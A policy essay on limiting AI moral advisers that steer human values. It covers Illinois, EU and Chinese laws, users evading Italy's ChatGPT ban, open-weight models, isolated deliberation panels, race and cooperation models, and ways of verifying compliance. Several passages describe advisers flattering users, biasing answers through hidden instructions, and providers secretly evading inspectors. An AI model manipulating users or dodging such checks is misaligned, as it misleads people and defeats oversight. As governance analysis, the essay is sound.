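Illinois went furthest in restricting AI therapy. The state regulator's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), presents the law as protecting patients. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, a licensed therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, keep notes and draft treatment plans that she then reviews and approves. She may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect a client's emotions or counsel the client directly. A company may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy.

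A similar law for moral advice would let the finance minister's economist consult any chatbot, but the minister could hear only from the economist. The economist would filter AI advice before it reached her, but the chatbot could still influence the economist, who would repeat its arguments with an expert's authority.

Whether the Illinois law applies also depends heavily on what a service is for. The law covers services that diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, and exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. A company might therefore try to avoid the law by no longer calling its service "therapy". A chatbot that helps a woman decide whether to forgive her brother could be giving therapy, moral advice or both. "Moral advice" would be even harder to define, since decisions about diets, divorces and discount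 rates all raise moral questions.

The EU's ban comes closest to prohibiting steering itself. It covers AI that uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy. The law firm Paul, Weiss says significant harm must also be reasonably likely. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to Latvia's central bank.

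This approach lets honest advisers argue at any length, but it makes breaches hard to prove. If the law allowed only yes-or-no answers, an inspector could easily spot a forbidden paragraph. To enforce the EU's ban, she has to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which El-Sayed and colleagues concede is hard, and then show that serious harm was likely, even though the harm from a bad discount rate may be a century away. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also describes supervision and enforcement as highly fragmented and decentralised. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million, but if its chance of being caught is one in a thousand, the expected fine is at most €700,000.

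China's rules are about the relationship between a chatbot and its user. Just Security explains that they cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of talking while sustaining an emotional connection. Xinhua (2026) reports that providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users control over their data. The five agencies behind the rules worried about emotional dependency and psychological harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

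These duties apply to the kind of AI companion that Barnes thought could become unusually persuasive. They don't apply to ordinary question-and-answer tools or, as the privacy association IAPP notes, to work assistants. A chatbot with no personality could therefore argue with the minister at length about future generations and remain exempt. But the exemption gives developers a reason to sell plainer products, and a law on moral advice could use the same incentive, for example by requiring expensive audits of open-ended advisers but not of those that give only checkable answers.

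There seem to be no published figures on how well companies comply with any of the three laws. The clearest evidence of compliance comes from China, where the South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable human-like custom agents, with the rules about to take effect. A $28,000 fine is negligible for companies that size, so they probably cared more about their relations with the regulator. A government with less power over its technology companies would need larger fines or better detection to get the same response.

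### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a market rule would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are suspicious of laws that single out a subject or a point of view, and moral argument is among the kinds of speech the amendment protects most strongly.

Even therapy is hard to regulate when it consists only of talk. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counsellor who only talks with her clients challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. The Supreme Court held that, as applied to her conversations, the law regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly. A state will probably find it harder to limit what an adviser tells adults about right and wrong than what a licensed professional says to a child.

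A limit on the form of answers is easier to defend because it takes no side. An adviser limited to yes or no can still give either answer. But a rule that applied only to moral questions would depend on the subject of the conversation. American courts normally uphold such a rule only if the government has a compelling reason for it and no milder measure would work. The government could cite Cheng and colleagues' finding that an AI's reply influenced people just as much when they knew an AI had written it. A court might still ask whether a better warning would have worked.

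Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, federal trial judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling. The users' right may be the bigger obstacle to a market rule, because a person who wants to read ten pages of moral argument has an interest in reading them whether or not a machine has a right to produce them.

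### What people did when they could not legally use ChatGPT

To work, a market rule that courts uphold must also change what people use. Italy provided a test in April 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the work of Italian software developers with that of developers in Austria, France and Spain. They used the public activity of more than 36,000 people on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks before and after the ban began.

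On a given day, about 23 percent of these developers recorded some output. The ban changed this by 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Italian developers became about a third less likely to mark a reported problem as solved. Less experienced developers produced slightly more than before, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that software releases fell by about half for two days, but the 2024 paper supersedes it.

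Many Italians apparently looked for a way around the ban. Searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's normalised scale on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent.

The study doesn't show how many people got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on the use of virtual private networks, and developers could also switch legally to Claude, Google's Bard or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Since some developers' output changed, the ban probably kept at least a few from using ChatGPT. A market rule would cover every hosted adviser, so users would have fewer legal substitutes than the Italians had. They would also have more than four weeks to learn how to get around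 the rule.

Evidence from a longer period comes from countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, including China, Russia and Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific writing. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", which made the polished text easier to detect.

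By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22 percent of new papers from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it was the only major public chatbot, use did not differ significantly between restricted and unrestricted countries. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was about 8 percentage points higher in restricted countries in biology and medicine, and about 2 points higher in a sample dominated by computing, physics and mathematics. People in restricted countries could buy ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers.

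These figures can't mean that prohibition increases chatbot use. Researchers in China, who wrote more than 80 percent of the papers from restricted countries, had strong reasons to want help with English. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found no sign that restrictions had reduced use. But demand may still have differed between, say, China and Japan. The study does show that use can remain very common despite restrictions on access among people who want the product badly enough.

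People may be less tempted to get around restrictions when they want moral advice. A scientist with a paper to publish has a good reason to buy a foreign phone number to avoid a restriction, while someone wondering how much to give to charity may settle for whatever adviser is already on her phone. A market rule could therefore work fairly well for casual users. The people most likely to get around it would be those with a position to defend, such as campaigners, officials and politicians, whose conclusions affect many others.

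### Models that anyone can copy

People who can run an unrestricted adviser themselves don't need access to a foreign company's service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to the summaries on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag averaged about three months in October 2025, and a year later it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Nobody seems to have measured the lag for persuasion.

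Open-weight models limit what any rule aimed at hosted services can achieve. A regulator can order a company to shorten the answers it sends from its own computers, but users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no company controls the answers. A government could forbid further publication, but it could not recall the copies people already had, and developers abroad would be bound only if their own governments agreed. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A market rule may therefore do more to delay access to a given level of unrestricted advice than to prevent it.

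The delay and inconvenience could still be useful. In the earlier illustration, the unrestricted adviser was worth 100 to a user and the restricted one 85, so she gained 15 by switching. Suppose a market rule removes the unrestricted adviser, and the best alternative is an open-weight model worth 92 that steers her just as much. If the trouble of setting it up reduces its value to her by 5, she gains only 2 by switching. A user who bears a fifth of the harm, or 6 points, now stays with the restricted adviser if she perceives at least a third of the risk.

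Once somebody has installed the model for her, she is spared the trouble and the gain rises to 7, so she leaves even if she perceives the whole risk. A market rule would therefore be most effective while unrestricted models were hard to use, which may not last because software developers are good at making products easier to use.

### Keeping jurors away from outside information

Courts forbid jurors to research their cases because the defendant can't answer evidence that the jury found in private. In England and Wales, Parliament made such research a criminal offence in 2015, punishable by up to two years in prison. A panel on the discount rate would have a similar reason to forbid unrestricted advisers, since nobody can reply to an argument that one member read in private.

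Some jurors break the rule. In *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), a study for the UK Ministry of Justice, Cheryl Thomas of University College London found that 5 percent of jurors in ordinary cases and 12 percent in high-profile cases admitted looking online for information about their case. If each of 12 jurors decided independently, the leakage calculation used earlier gives a 46 percent chance that at least one looked in an ordinary case and a 78 percent chance in a high-profile one. The true rates may be higher, because jurors had to admit misconduct to be counted.

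Some of this may have been confusion. Legal Current's *Some jurors in England and Wales confused about rule on internet use* reports a later study by Thomas's team, in which 23 percent of jurors misunderstood the rule. Most of them thought it was stricter than it was, with 16 percent of all jurors believing they could not go online at all, even to check their email. Another 5 percent believed there was no restriction, and 2 percent thought they could look up the case as long as it did not influence them. The study questioned 239 jurors, according to Pursuit's *Judge, jury and Google*, so only about 17 people thought they had more freedom than they did. Thomas concluded that the "vast majority" understood and followed the rules, as Thomson Reuters (2013) reported, but these figures don't measure how many jurors followed them.

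American evidence is less precise. Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters surveyed judges, lawyers and jurors after civil and criminal trials for *Juror and Jury Use of New Media*. Jurors said they had wanted to look up information relevant to the trial, but the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, notes in its summary that it was unclear whether they accurately reported their actual internet use.

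Courts mostly find out about breaches from other people. In 2008 an English juror who couldn't decide how to vote described the case on Facebook and held a poll. *Jurors and the Internet* recounts that an anonymous tip alerted the judge, who dismissed her. In New Jersey, lawyers may not question jurors after a trial without good cause, so the National Law Review advises them to have the judge ask jurors to report one another. A juror who consults a chatbot privately leaves much less for others to notice than one who posts a poll. Fellow jurors might become suspicious only if her arguments were unusually polished.

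Where a judge thinks instructions won't be enough, some courts can sequester the jury, housing jurors together under supervision and controlling their contact with the outside world. This is the closest existing equivalent to a room where a panel can use only its restricted adviser. Sequestering a panel would stop nearly all leakage if officials collected every phone, but it would be very hard on the members. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent 265 days sequestered in 1995. Few people with jobs or children could accept that, so the resulting panel would not represent the public well.

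### Why a panel is easier to control than a public

A procedural rule applies to a known group for a known time. A panel of 12 that sits for ten days would have to comply for 120 person-days, while a market rule in a country with 50 million adults would require about 18 billion person-days of compliance every year. Officials can also explain the rule to 12 people face to face, collect their phones each morning and replace a member who breaks it. If the breach has spoiled the deliberation, they can discharge the whole panel and start again with new members, as courts have done with juries, but a government has no equivalent remedy when the public breaks a market rule.

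The free-speech objection is also weaker. Members accept the limit as a condition of serving, and companies may still sell any advice to everyone else. A member who objects can decline to serve or consult an unrestricted adviser after the panel has reported.

The main drawback is that the panel loses good arguments and useful corrections. Jurors in a trial lose less because opposing lawyers present evidence and a judge explains the law, so they get a fairly full case without searching for one. A panel with only a yes-or-no adviser would be much worse off, so its organisers would need to supply human experts on several sides and a way for members to ask for more. For example, a member who wanted a chatbot's reasons could submit her question to a clerk, who would give everyone the chatbot's answer with a critic's reply. This would relax the restriction, but members would have less reason to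 leak, and the whole panel would know where the argument came from.

Procedural rules also concentrate power in whoever writes them. If the approved adviser leans towards a high discount rate, all 12 members receive the same biased answer, and the rules forbid them from consulting anything that would expose the bias. Courts manage a similar danger by letting both sides challenge evidence in public. A panel's organisers could publish every question and answer, and let critics test the adviser before the members meet.

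A rule like this is hard to extend to people who govern continuously. A minister can't give up her phone for months, and she will hear from colleagues and lobbyists who use unrestricted advisers. She could hand the moral question to a panel, but she would then have to decide how far its answer binds her.

Even a perfectly isolated panel starts with the opinions its members bring. A court can usually find 12 people who know little about a particular burglary, but it would be much harder to find 12 adults who had never discussed right and wrong with a chatbot. A state that wanted moral reflection to last for decades would have to draw each new panel from a public that had been talking to unrestricted advisers all along.

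## Coordinating restrictions among developers and states

A law binds only one country and a panel's rules bind only one body, so outsiders can keep using less restricted advisers. Developers or governments could instead agree to restrict their advisers together, so that nobody loses users or influence by doing it first. Whether such an agreement would last depends on what each party gains by breaking it and on whether the others would notice.

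### A race that the least cautious can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

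Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

In the case of moral advice, s can represent the degree of restriction. Two developers compete to supply the adviser that a society consults on moral questions. Better research makes an adviser more attractive and restriction makes it less attractive. The chance that the winning adviser leads the society to a mistaken view is 1 − s.

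Suppose that e = 1 and µ = 1, that neither developer knows how capable either of them is, and that both choose s = 0.9. If one lowers its restriction by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e = 0.9, so it gains about 0.009. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its adviser is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs 0.005. The developer therefore relaxes the restriction, and its rival does the same. They stop at s = 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal. With n teams, the stopping point is

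s = µ / (e × n),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Had both developers stayed at s = 1, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster. The table gives the risk for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
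| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both increase the risk here and, less obviously, so does knowing more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), which is x / 2 in the first row. Since x is at most 1, no team restricts itself more than it would if it didn't know its capability, and weak teams restrict themselves much less. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader always wins and chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it chose a higher s, the runner-up would gain by restricting itself less than the leader.

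The risk falls when capability matters more. With two teams and e = 1, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the three figures to 0, 33 and 42 percent. Adding teams can also lower the risk if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

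For advisers, µ is high when users care more about good research than about the adviser's freedom to explain it, as they might with an estimate of flood damage, and low when they mainly want an argument. Developers publish benchmark scores and test one another's products, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. If so, the leading developer could restrict its adviser only as far as its lead allowed.

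### Where advisers differ from the race

The model assumes that a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone else, but a company whose adviser misleads a society about future generations may lose nothing. If each developer bears only a share a of the harm, and teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, then s = a × µ / (e × n). With two developers who each bear a fifth of the harm, s falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent.

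The race also ends with one winner, whereas several advisers can share a market for years, and an unrestricted adviser that comes second still steers its own users. But developers that compete repeatedly can respond to one another, which makes cooperation easier than in a single race.

Finally, s = 1 means total safety in the model, but a fully restricted adviser can still tell users they were right, so some risk would remain even if everybody kept to the agreement.

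### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when competing companies would keep to a common standard of care. Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. It should cooperate too if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is now its payoff if both cooperate, b if it alone does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. From this they derive five conditions that favour cooperation, which are high trust (p), a large shared upside (a), low exposure when cooperating alone (a higher b), little advantage from cheating (a lower c) and a large shared downside (a lower d).

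Suppose a company's payoff is a = 10 if it and its rival both restrict their advisers, b = 0 if only the company does, c = 8 if only the rival does, and d = 4 if neither does. Restricting is then the better choice if the company is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will restrict too. Raising a or b by 2, or lowering c or d by 2, reduces that threshold to one half. But if c were 12, restricting would be the worse choice even if the company were certain that its rival would restrict.

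Developers of moral advisers will find it hard to trust one another to keep an agreement, because a developer can subscribe to a rival's chatbot and check whether its answers are short, but it can't see what the rival supplies privately to a government. The agreement's shared benefit is a public that reasons for itself, and much of that benefit goes to people who will never pay the company anything. How much a company risks by restricting its products when its rivals don't depends on which products the agreement covers. It could lose most of its users if it restricted all of them, but it would lose very little if it restricted only the version for official panels.

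Groups that compete for adherents gain the most from cheating, because a persuasive adviser helps them keep members. The advantage also grows when rivals are close together, as Askell and colleagues point out, and the leading AI companies are close. The shared downside may be the weakest point. Two companies or states that both use unrestricted advisers might be heading for a serious moral mistake, but without an accident to reveal it, d would look acceptable to both.

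Competition law prohibits companies from colluding at their customers' expense, and an agreement to sell less helpful advisers could look like collusion. Developers might need a government's approval before they could even negotiate such an agreement.

Self-regulation may still need a regulator. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of industry self-regulation in the United States. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

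### What companies promised in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge when it revised the policy in February 2026. Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts when competitors know each other's capabilities, because the leader's caution then depends on its lead. Anthropic did not need anyone else's consent to make the change.

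In September, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Outside evaluators would give rivals some evidence of how a company behaves, and a company gives up little by admitting them first. Coordinating the pace requires more trust because it means giving up an advantage.

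President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document.

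The outside auditor makes the accord stronger than a company's promise to itself. But Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting different standards, so neither would have much reason to trust the other. The companies did promise to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows for the measures to become law later.

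Under the accord, the companies agreed to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into computer systems. Neither these risks nor the accord's controls concern moral advice. An auditor can look for evidence of a break-in but has no comparable way to show that a chatbot gave a minister a one-sided account of her duties to future generations.

### What the United States and China have agreed

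After a summit in late September 2026, the US and China agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. An analyst told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Neither side would inspect the other, so the channel would work only if the country with the problem admitted it.

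Before the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). At the summit, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit, held days after Washington tightened its chip controls, brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

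The next day, Bessent also claimed that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence, he moved from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", a much narrower category. He was speaking on television and described no way of checking, so it is uncertain exactly what China accepted.

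### The nuclear statement

The clearest precedent is from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

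Two months earlier, China had declined to join about 60 countries in a similar but broader pledge at a conference in Seoul, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports. The Seoul text called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself, not the actions that inform it. This narrower scope may have made the Lima statement easier for China to accept, though China may also have had other reasons to prefer a statement made with one rival to a document drafted at a conference.

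Rules on how AI may inform a leader's decision matter most for restricted advisers. The Lima statement would let an AI argue at any length for a missile launch, because a president it persuaded would still have made the decision. The Seoul text requires people to stay involved in informing the decision, but it doesn't limit what an AI may tell them.

The nuclear statement meets most of the conditions for cooperation. Neither country wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and the danger to both is obvious. Each would probably keep human control even if the other did not, so neither gives up much by keeping the promise or gains much by breaking it. Moral advice poses no such obvious danger, although an agreement limited to a few deliberations could also be easy to keep.

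Neither government can check that the other is complying. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds broad but loose agreement on the principle among the nuclear powers, which had no common definitions and were not discussing how to apply or enforce it. Such a statement can hold without inspection while both sides want to comply anyway, but it gives much less reassurance about a restriction that one side would like to escape.

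### What an inspector could observe

As with a national law, an inspector could check the form of an adviser's answers much more easily than their influence. She would need the record of the whole conversation, because short answers can add up to a long message. Testing the product before release would not be enough. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which deals with data protection, points out that the same system can follow the rules in one dialogue and break them in another with no change to its code, instructions or weights.

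An inspector could not tell from a record of short answers whether the adviser had flattered the user, left an option off a list or consistently favoured a high discount rate. To detect a consistent bias, the inspector would need many answers to comparable questions and a view of what an unbiased adviser would have said. Two states that disagree about morality are unlikely to share that view.

Most conversations are also private. If each of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in 2025 had one conversation a week, reading them all at one a minute would take about 330,000 full-time inspectors. People would object to inspectors reading their conversations, and might stop asking an adviser honest questions about their marriages or faith. Software that counted words without storing them would be less intrusive, but it could check only a conversation's form, not its content.

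Inspectors could instead pose as ordinary users. If a company secretly gave unrestricted answers in one conversation out of 10,000, an inspector who held 1,000 test conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of encountering such an answer. The chance would be lower if the company recognised inspectors or gave these answers only to politicians.

Technical proofs could show which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of ways to govern AI while it is in use, covers trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip designed to resist tampering. The survey rates their use for this purpose as feasible in the near term and suggests that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. But it notes that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such protection for their services.

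*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a verification method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It lets a user detect whether the company substituted a model that behaves very differently from the promised one. A copy of the promised model with a slight lean on moral questions might be too similar to the original to detect.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs that reveal neither a model's weights nor the hidden instructions its operator gives it. This secrecy could make agreement easier. In the race model, knowing a rival's capability usually makes matters worse, while evidence that a rival is keeping its promise builds trust, so the ideal inspection would reveal only whether the restriction is in place. But hidden instructions might tell an adviser which moral views to favour, so an inspector would need to read them or rule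 this out some other way.

Inspectors also have to find advisers that nobody declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking the declared uses of large computing facilities from checking that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is hard to monitor everything a deployed model does, because inspectors have to know about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and watching that centre closely. This can't work for open-weight models, which people already have on their own computers.

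Advice is especially hard to control because it takes up so little data. Under one of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas for limiting AI development, inspectors would restrict the flow of data in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips could not join a large training run but could still answer questions in text. Ten pages of moral argument are only about 30 kilobytes, so the limit would let them through. Scher and Thiergart also warn that most of the methods they examine need years of further research, although physical inspections can often substitute for them.

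### Checking a few deliberations

An agreement confined to a few official deliberations would avoid many of these problems. Suppose two governments each appoint a panel to consider what their country owes future generations, and agree that the panels will use only restricted advisers. If a panel asks 50 questions a day for ten days, two inspectors could read all 500 answers. The members would know in advance that outsiders would see the record, so nobody's private conversations would be exposed.

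The governments could run the adviser on an isolated machine and record everything that enters or leaves it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this kind of recording for much larger computing clusters. The inspectors would still have to judge from the recordings whether the adviser's answers followed the rules.

Mutual suspicion could be useful here. The United States and China could each run a copy of the panel's adviser, since neither would be likely to help the other cheat. The paper on lightweight proofs includes a method for resolving disagreements between two servers that run the same model, as long as at least one runs it honestly. If their answers differ, a referee can find out which is right. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, so a model with a trillion parameters would take about 40 steps,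 ignoring constants. The two countries would have to share the model, so they would probably choose one with open weights. The method would also miss any bias in the model itself, because both copies would have it.

The conditions for cooperation are also better here. Each government could keep using unrestricted advisers for everything else, so it would risk less, and it would gain little by cheating on one panel. Hanson's objection that only a world government could make everyone wait is weaker when the agreement covers two dozen people for ten days. A government that objects to limits set by a supplier, as the Pentagon does, would be setting these limits itself.

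The members are harder to check than the machine because they might consult a chatbot at home, even if inspectors watch the meeting room. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well for many kinds of agreement, and both are practical with 12 people. The governments would also have to let foreign inspectors see how their panels reason about national values, and they might refuse. They could seal the records until the panels had reported, but then a breach would be discovered only afterwards.

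Even a complete record would cover only the panel. A government could have its panel deliberate carefully for the inspectors while its leaders decided the question elsewhere with an unrestricted adviser. The agreement could make this harder by requiring each government to publish its panel's conclusions and explain any departure from them, although the leaders could ask the same unrestricted adviser to write the explanation.
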